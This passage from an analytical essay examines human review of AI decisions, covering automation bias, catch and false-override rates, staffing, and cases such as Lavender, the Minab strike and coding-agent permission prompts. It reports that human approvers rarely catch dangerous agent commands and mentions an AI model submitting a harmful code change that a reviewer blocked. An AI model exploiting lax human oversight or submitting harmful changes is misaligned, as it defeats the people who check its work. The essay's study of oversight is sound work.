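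For people working alone, premise 2 is therefore about half right. The woman applying to the town can't know which official will get her file or what sort of day that official will be having. But if the town tracked decisions by official and sometimes gave several officials the same file, it could predict much of the difference between their decisions.

### Following a machine that is wrong

A machine's proposal can lead the person reviewing it into two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts a wrong output, as when the town's official signs a mistaken refusal. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks something because the machine did not flag it. An official who opens only the files the system marks as doubtful will miss every doubtful file it failed to mark.

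A copied mistake does not by itself prove automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes the bias as relying too much on the machine, and how much is too much depends on how well the person would do without it. Someone who is right 70% of the time, and cannot tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones, does best to follow a machine that is right 90% of the time. That person will copy all its errors and still make fewer than they would alone.

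In a 2023 experiment reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or from designs with clear limits, and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

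Training people to evaluate AI output critically does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included this training. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to use recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave these doctors an average score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors given flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

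The trial found that doctors did worse with partly wrong AI advice than with correct advice, as anyone who uses advice would. Because no group worked without AI, the trial doesn't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have on their own.

### A machine that got worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, did measure people's unaided judgment. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers call them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and only 11 were experienced. All had read beforehand that the system was 96% accurate in testing.

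The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and then 0%. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half first gave an answer and said how sure they were of it, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

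Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, 58% is also the catch rate there, the share of the AI's errors that participants corrected. Tossing a coin would have caught 50%. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and these first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so difficulty hearing murmurs can't alone explain the drop. From the second block on, the final answers were less accurate than these first answers, so participants were giving up right answers for the AI's wrong ones.

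Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, the figure rose to 37.5%. Trust in the system fell only slightly over the session. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner, although those answers had not got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

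The study is small, and 11 experienced doctors are too few to show much about experience. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, and it is impossible to tell how much of the last block's result came from the mismatched pictures and how much from the wrong answers. A hospital system would probably deteriorate more slowly, perhaps over months, which might make the change even harder to notice.

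People do notice errors under some conditions. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 82% of participants reported spotting mistakes in an AI's advice, and 93% did if the researchers had warned them that it could err. But a reviewer can notice that a system makes mistakes without noticing that it makes three times as many as last month. They would need to count the mistakes to see the increase, and few reviewers do.

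### Learning from results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers learn to correct for a faulty machine when they see how cases turn out. The study recruited 105 doctors online. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a drug, and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. An AI label described half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. Whatever the label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were meaningless.

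The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. For a typical doctor, that means ten fewer doses for the second group. Each dose raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so this amounts to about five fewer recoveries among 30 people. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked on a scale from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the first and 51 for the second. Neither their attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was made a significant difference to how often they treated.

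Some of this is reasonable. A doctor who treated 17 "barely sensitive" patients could easily have seen 10 recover or 14, so one session could not rule out a modest difference between the groups, and nobody had told the doctors that the labels were suspect. The doctors' behavior in the second experiment is harder to excuse. There, 118 doctors could prescribe a drug that did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors again treated "highly sensitive" patients far more often than the rest, 78% against 37%. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the right answer was zero for both. The difference between the ratings followed the machine's labels, but the belief that the drug worked at all was the doctors' own error. It is a well-known one, since people often credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway.

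Vinas and colleagues concede that the task was far simpler than clinical work. Real doctors know a patient's history, and someone trained in clinical research might have withheld the drug from a few patients in each group to see what happened.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

In the heart-sound experiment, making reviewers commit to an answer before they saw the AI's did not help. Psychologists call this kind of technique cognitive forcing, and it is meant to give reviewers a view of their own to compare with the machine's. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

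Other evidence points the other way. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a 2026 study led by Orson Xu in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to family doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Experienced doctors were not swayed when the tool was wrong, while medical students were more easily misled. But doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first, especially if it came with an explanation.

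A third trial, reported in Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), found little difference between the two orders. Seventy doctors worked through written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%. That difference could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The order did affect the AI's answers. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI went first. The AI could see the doctor's answer, and its own list moved towards it. An office that wants two independent opinions has to collect both before either side sees the other's.

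These results are hard to reconcile fully. The tasks differed, and so did what people knew about the tool. Answering first doesn't seem to reliably protect a reviewer who believes the machine is nearly always right.

Recording the reviewer's first answer also lets the organisation compare it with the machine's, whatever the reviewer finally decides. None of these trials tested this use. Suppose the participants in the heart-sound experiment were right 75% of the time unaided, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. They would have disagreed with it on 30% of recordings in the first block and 75% in the last. With 24 people judging ten recordings each in each block, that is 72 disagreements and then 180. A hospital that counted them would have known that something had changed, even though most of the participants did not.

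### Would any wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice misleads doctors whoever gives it, and that experiments like these don't show that machines differ in this respect. The objection is reasonable, because the trials by Qazi's group, Vinas and colleagues, and Schlicker and colleagues had no group that got the same bad advice from a person. An earlier experiment by Vinas's group also supports it, since members of the public followed false patient labels in much the same way, though the researchers had not presented those labels as the work of an AI.

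*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this directly with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because the student had either four correct answers and deserved 8, or one and deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

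A teacher who left the proposed mark unchanged would have been 3 points off. When the mark was too harsh and came from a colleague, teachers were on average 1.4 points off. When it was labelled as an algorithm's, their error was about 0.3 points, or 22%, larger. When the mark was too generous, they were on average 1.9 points off with a colleague's mark and 1.8 with an algorithm's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since teachers could see the correct answers, ignorance of the subject can't explain much of this error. Goulas and colleagues had no group of teachers marking without a proposed mark, so some of the error may be carelessness.

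On this evidence, Zwaan and colleagues are right that most of the pull comes from seeing any answer at all. Labeling the answer as a machine's made a modest difference, and only when the error went against the student. A town should therefore be wary of adding a second official who reads the first one's decision, since that official would face the same pull. Comparisons with the past should also take this into account, because junior doctors were at risk of following a senior colleague's mistakes long before AI.

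Whether a wrong proposal comes from a program or a colleague matters less for premise 2, because the reviewer's error is likely to follow the proposal either way. But a mistaken colleague misleads only the few people who ask for advice, whereas a program installed in every benefits office gives the same wrong proposal to every official who handles that kind of claim.

### Mistakes that go together

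The usual case for a second check assumes that the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the first person's. How often a wrong output survives review depends on two quantities:

P(wrong output gets through) = P(machine is wrong) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the machine is wrong)

Suppose the town's machine gets 1,000 of 10,000 claims wrong, and an official deciding alone would get 20% wrong. If the two sets of mistakes were independent, the official would miss 20% of the machine's errors, and 200 would get through. If the official missed 42% of them, as participants did in the last block of the heart-sound experiment, 420 would get through. The 42% comes from a different task, so the second figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out correct proposals that the official wrongly overturns. But the official's error rate when working alone is not a substitute for the rate at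 which they miss the machine's errors.

Automation bias is only part of the reason people and AI make the same mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. For cases where a person and the AI disagreed, it examined what a second person who had seen neither answer would say. The second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. These people could not have been copying the AI, because they had not seen its answer. Some cases are hard or misleading for both people and AI, so hiding the AI's answer reduces the overlap in mistakes but does not eliminate it.

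Reviewers tend to overlook the correlation between their own errors and the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists treat their own information and the AI's prediction as if they were statistically independent. Suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present, and the radiologist and the AI are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent and both said the disease was present, the odds that it was would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. If they always agreed because both were reacting to the same shadow on the image, the second opinion would add nothing and the odds would stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who assumes the errors are independent when they are closely correlated will be too sure and may skip a further test.

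This makes reviewers' errors much more predictable than premise 2 allows. An auditor who finds that the town's machine wrongly refuses seasonal workers can expect to find that reviewers across the whole staff have signed off on those refusals. The critic's premise 2 is therefore partly wrong, but this doesn't help the defender of review much, because a reviewer who repeats the machine's mistakes adds no random error and corrects none of the machine's.

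### Distrusting a good machine

Reviewers can also err by rejecting correct output. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a general reluctance to use a program's advice, even when it is better than one's own judgment. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants would have scored 90% by accepting every answer from the system, but they scored 81%.

The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that in many settings, people more often keep a wrong answer than give up a right one because of the AI. When the AI contradicted an answer people already had, they adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Out of 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted the person in about 21 and wrongly in about 13, so people missed roughly 14 chances to correct themselves and gave up a right answer about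 three times. This tendency to keep their own answers protects people from a poor AI but wastes much of the advice of a good one.

Overconfidence seems to explain much of the human error in reviewing AI decisions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, chiefly because they overrated the accuracy of their own judgment. The same people put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore give the AI's prediction too little weight and still check less carefully because of it.

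Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) found evidence that people overseeing an AI's recommendations moved towards discrimination when the system suggested it, and that some distrusted fair recommendations. Both failures matter where the aim is to prevent discrimination. Overrides that come from distrust also follow the reviewer's own leanings, which differ from one reviewer to the next. An auditor therefore has to look for these errors in each reviewer's overrides, not in the machine's weak spots.

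Berger and colleagues trace both failures chiefly to people's difficulty in telling right advice from wrong. Urging reviewers to trust the machine less would make them catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct answers. A sign of which outputs deserve suspicion would help, and Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, which the researchers calculated by averaging the ratings of three models from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of uncertainty from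 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true gain could be small.

However, the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and three other models had a fair chance of recognising them. If the models all made the same mistake, as in the cases Kim and colleagues found, the traffic light could show green on a wrong answer and give the doctor another reason to accept it.

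## Review under time pressure and high volume

According to Premise 2, people err most unpredictably under time pressure. The doctors who received flawed advice from Qazi's group had more than twelve minutes for each case, so they were under little time pressure. An organisation that buys an AI system to get through more work seldom gives its reviewers that long. The time it can give them depends on how many reviewers it employs.

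### Staffing decides the time per case

For case-by-case review, the sum is:

reviewers needed = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ minutes in a working day

If a national agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a day and wants an official to spend six minutes on each, it needs 1,000 hours of review a day, or 125 officials working eight-hour days. At 20 seconds a claim, it needs about 56 hours, or seven officials. These staffing figures don't account for breaks, sick leave or difficult claims.

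The number of reviewers also determines how long each review can take. An agency that employs seven reviewers for this work has chosen to give them 20 seconds a claim, whatever its guidelines require. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read some 80 words in that time, which may cover the machine's summary but not the payslips behind it.

Suppose the machine gets 500 of the 10,000 claims wrong. Each mistake shows up in only one of the six documents in the file and is equally likely to be in any of them. Each document takes a minute to read.

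| Time per claim | Reviewers needed | Documents read | Most errors they could catch, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 125 | 6 | 500 |
| 2 minutes | 42 | 2 | about 167 |
| 20 seconds | 7 | none, only the summary | 0 |

Real catch rates would not follow the table closely, because a practised official opens the most telling document first, and an official who reads everything can still overlook the fault. But the last column is an upper limit, which the agency sets before reviewers can make any mistakes, when it decides how many people to hire.

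### What people leave out when they hurry

People short of time work faster, and they may also change how they decide. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, had people choose between gambles whose odds and prizes were hidden in boxes on a screen until they opened them. Under a time limit, people opened boxes faster and skipped some. When the limit was severe, they also compared the gambles on one or two features instead of weighing up each gamble as a whole. This is often sensible, because finishing a rough comparison can lead to a better choice than abandoning a careful calculation halfway. A reviewer who can see an AI system's answer has an even quicker option, which is to accept it.

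Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied the time people had for such decisions. Volunteers recruited online predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. They saw an AI system's prediction for each student and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to answer. The researchers had deliberately made some of the AI's predictions wrong, and the longer people had, the more often they rejected these. The researchers explain this by anchoring: people start from the answer they are shown and adjust away from it, which takes time, so those in a hurry stay close to it.

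In a second experiment, the researchers kept the total time limited but gave people more of it for cases where the AI was unsure. This helped when the AI was both unsure and wrong, provided people also saw an explanation of its prediction. Neither experiment used professionals, and 25 seconds is still very little time, so the results don't show whether a caseworker would benefit from a tenth minute on a case.

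The 20-second figure in the table comes from an allegation in Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham about a system called Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. Officers also said they knew that roughly 10% of the system's choices were mistakes. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its analysts examined each target independently.

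If the officers' account is right, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. A 10% error rate would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The check on sex could catch a mistake only if the system had picked a woman, so a man it had confused with somebody else would always pass. Reviewers who use one cue will miss the same cases regardless of who they are or how tired they feel, so their errors are predictable.

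### Watching for something rare

Even reviewers with enough time find it hard to keep paying attention when almost everything is in order. In Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. After the first half-hour, they missed noticeably more of the double jumps.

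Even in short tasks, people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people gave up looking sooner because they had seen so many pictures without one.

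Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors when the machine is more accurate. Suppose officials missed wrong proposals at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found for tools, though reading a file is a different task. If the machine got 1,000 of 10,000 claims wrong, they would catch 840 errors and miss 160. If the supplier improved it so that it got only 100 wrong, they would catch 70 and miss 30. Claimants would be much better off with the improved machine. But at six minutes a claim, the review time for each error caught would rise from a little over one hour to more than 14, and a manager who noticed would be tempted to shorten the reviews.

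### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

Programmers who use AI agents face this problem many times a day. A coding agent asks permission before it runs a command on the user's computer, and most of the commands are harmless. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since 97% of the requests may deserve approval. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work. They may review one plan for the whole job more carefully than the fiftieth request about a detail, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

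A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking permission to run shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on the machine.

To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request changed into a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

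Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier, a second AI system that checks each command, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. As a second check, the testers would have caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier let through, about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Six is too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result fits what Berger and colleagues found about cases that are hard for people and machines alike.

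Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, and they have two weaknesses as evidence about human review. The testers were working on an invented project, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at stake. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands and leaves out how often each side blocked safe ones, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

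It may even be reasonable to approve requests without reading them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 30 seconds to read carefully, a user spends more than eight hours reading for each dangerous command found. That is too long if the worst case is a lost scratch file, but worthwhile if the agent can delete a company's customer database. Users in both situations see the same small approval box.

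Reviewers who do look at an agent's work often take shortcuts. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Reviewers do sometimes stop an agent. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a human reviewer blocked a harmful code change that an AI model had submitted to a real software project.

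### Skills that fade without use

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a difficulty that rest and good staffing would not remove. Writing mainly about industrial control rooms, she argued that designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but leave the operators every task they do not know how to automate. In practice, the operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

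Taking over an automated plant requires more skill than running it normally, because operators step in when something unusual has happened. But operators who no longer run the plant by hand lose that skill, and they also know less about the plant's current state. Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned to run them manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She also asked how people could check a computer that was given the job because it made decisions better or faster than they did. A person monitoring the computer can judge only whether its results look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible.

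Some recent evidence from medicine fits her argument. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

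The study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The centres also carried out far more colonoscopies in the later period, 1,382 against 795, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed rather than less skilled. The effects of workload and loss of skill are hard to separate in an ordinary workplace, because automation is usually meant to raise the number of cases.

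Loss of skill also makes a proper review take longer. An official who used to calculate benefits every day can spot an odd figure at a glance, while one who has only ever approved the machine's figures has to work it out from the beginning. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about such newcomers, who may never acquire the knowledge they need to step in. Their managers see officials agreeing with the machine nearly every time and may conclude that six minutes is more time than a review needs.

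### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The Pentagon has not published its internal review of the strike. Most public information about the review comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to anonymous officials involved in it and to more than two dozen other people. The Los Angeles Times also published their account as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the review until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

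The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017, it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the military's main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for almost seven years.

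That entry then went into Maven, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data streams and helps commanders plan operations. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. The school was one of the recommended targets for the first day.

It is unclear how much the AI contributed to the choice. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, the Anthropic language model that was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. None of the reporting shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

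People reviewed the target at several stages. The usual sequence, which the military calls the kill chain, includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that investigators found confidence in the site's classification as military stayed high throughout the process.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff had only days to assess them because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before. A lawyer who had to read 1,000 proposals in three twelve-hour days would have about two minutes for each. According to The Free Press Journal, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that soldiers under attack have no time to plan, whereas the United States selected these targets in advance for an operation it began by choice.

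Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the units that work to prevent civilian deaths by about 90%. Central Command carried out the strike, and its team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on the team reviewed the Minab target. Such reviews, which can include mapping a target's civilian surroundings, were optional but had become routine. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

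Officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or any gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and these have caught some anomalies.

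A UN fact-finding mission reached a much harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission held that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also said they had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, a detail missing from Bloomberg's explanation. Outdated intelligence appears in both accounts. The mission cited civil society groups who thought it the most likely cause, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). The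 US State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

### Whose error was it?

In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably a common kind of human error in wartime, not new technology. They were right in the sense that Maven handled the site as a military facility because its record called it one, and the mistake in that record was human. Someone had identified the site correctly in 2019, but no one had updated the database.

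But a recommendation to strike a school misidentified as a naval base is still a wrong output. The functions Palantir added later suggest that software could have looked for conflicting evidence beforehand. Whether Palantir or the Pentagon was at fault for not having them sooner depends partly on what the Pentagon asked for, and people familiar with the contracts say the government was responsible for the quality of the data. Who should be legally responsible is a separate question.

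According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for the sake of "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with staff trusting Maven to flag old data. Perhaps the alerts only marked a record as old, without showing that the building had changed. If hundreds of records carried such alerts, staff may have stopped paying attention to them, as programmers often do with permission requests. If CNN's sources are right, though, the people who decided there was no time to check made the worst error.

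Several reviews did little good because they all relied on one source. If five reviewers with separate evidence each had an even chance of noticing the school, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But reviewers reading the same database entry could not find a school that the entry did not mention, however many of them there were. One person with a recent satellite photograph might have noticed it.

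Minab therefore fits premise 1 fairly well, since the fault lay in one old record that investigators later traced. It fits premise 2 badly, because the reviewers all repeated the database's error, as one would expect of people who had only days to approve more than 1,000 targets. It doesn't directly support premise 3 either, because the reviewers passed on an existing error, and without them the missiles would presumably have hit the same building. To judge whether the review was worthwhile, an outsider would need to know how many other proposed targets the reviewers rejected, and how many of those targets were mistakes.

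## When a reviewer lowers the error rate and when one raises it

According to premise 3, a reviewer adds more error than the review removes. An organisation with good records of its own decisions can test this with three numbers. It needs the AI system's error rate, e, the reviewer's catch rate, c, and the false-override rate, f, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. Then:

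final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The term e(1 − c) covers the machine's mistakes that survive review, and (1 − e)f covers the right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the town's officials catch 40% of the machine's wrong proposals and spoil 3% of its right ones. The result for 10,000 claims depends on how good the machine is:

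| Machine's error rate | Machine's mistakes | Officials correct | Officials spoil | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 (8.7%) |
| 7% | 700 | 280 | 279 | 699 (7.0%) |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 294 | 414 (4.1%) |

The officials are equally skilled in every row. They reduce errors when the machine is wrong 10% of the time and add errors when it is wrong 2% of the time, because a more accurate machine leaves them fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly overturn. The break-even error rate is f/(c + f), here 0.03/0.43, or about 7%. Premise 3 is therefore true of some offices and false of others, and it can become true when an office upgrades its software, even if nothing else changes.

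When a very accurate machine is wrong once in 100 cases, even a reviewer who catches every mistake must spoil fewer than about 1% of the right answers to lower the error rate. Reviewers also tend to catch a smaller share of mistakes as mistakes become rarer, as people did when searching luggage for tools, so the fixed 40% in the bottom row overstates the share they would catch.

The formula also leaves out the time that reviewing takes. At six minutes a claim, the officials in the top row need nearly eight hours to reduce the number of mistakes by one.

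### Checking only the overrides

An office can find out which side of the break-even point it is on by checking a sample of its overrides, without rechecking every claim. When there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so review lowers the error rate exactly when more than half the overrides are right. In the top row of the table, the officials override 670 proposals and are right in 400 of them, or 60%. In the bottom row they override 374 and are right in 80, or 21%. An auditor could tell these two offices apart by checking 100 overrides from each.

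*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a more general version of this condition. It considers a person and a machine that each form a view, and when they agree, that view is the final decision. The final decision is more accurate than either of them alone if and only if the machine was wrong in most of the disagreements that end with the person's answer, and the person was wrong in most of those that end with the machine's answer.

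They also collected counts from seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. Their counts give all the quantities in the formula:

| Study | AI's error rate | Catch rate | False-override rate | Break-even | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 22.2% | 86% | 11.2% | 11% | 11.8% |
| Growths in the bowel | 27.1% | 42% | 5.5% | 12% | 19.8% |
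| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 20.0% | 63% | 10.4% | 14% | 15.8% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 19.2% | 39% | 9.9% | 20% | 19.7% |
| Knee MRI scans | 19.8% | 66% | 20.0% | 23% | 22.7% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 16.5% | 49% | 16.3% | 25% | 22.1% |
| Heart traces | 30.0% | 29% | 17.3% | 38% | 33.6% |

The doctors lowered the AI's error rate in three studies and raised it in four. Correcting a large share of the AI's mistakes did not always lower the error rate. The radiologists who read knee scans corrected two thirds of the AI's mistakes, 203 in all, but changed 249 of its right answers to wrong ones. The specialists who looked for growths in the bowel corrected a much smaller share but still lowered the error rate a lot, because they left most of the right answers alone.

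These figures do not show how the same doctors would perform in their own clinics. Five of the studies used simulated AI, and the spinal X-ray study has only 288 decisions. The AI systems were wrong between 16% and 30% of the time, and a hospital or town would probably want a better one. With these doctors' catch and false-override rates, a system that was wrong 5% of the time would have been more accurate without their review in all seven studies.

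### When one kind of mistake does more harm

So far, every mistake has counted the same. Suppose the town's machine errs only by refusing people who qualify, and its officials err only by paying people who don't. A wrong refusal may cost a family its rent, so the town might decide that it is five times as harmful as a wrong payment. If a missed error counts w times as much as a false override, review reduces harm when:

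w × e × c > (1 − e) × f

At an error rate of 2%, the machine alone makes 200 wrong refusals, which count as 1,000 units of harm at five units each. After review, 120 wrong refusals remain, worth 600 units, and the officials have added 294 wrong payments at one unit each, for a total of 894. Review therefore reduces the harm even though it raises the number of mistakes from 200 to 414. At this error rate, it reduces the harm for any weight on wrong refusals above about 3.7. With a weight of five, the break-even error rate falls from 7% to about 1.5%.

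But the weight favors review only if the officials' mistakes are the milder kind. A suspicious official might refuse people whom the machine had rightly approved. The 294 added mistakes would then be wrong refusals too, and review would raise the harm from 1,000 units to 2,070. The town needs to know whether its officials' overrides are mostly approvals or refusals, as well as how many there are.

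### What hundreds of experiments found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. To combine tests that use different scales, researchers often use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If g is 0.5, one group's average is half a standard deviation above the other's.

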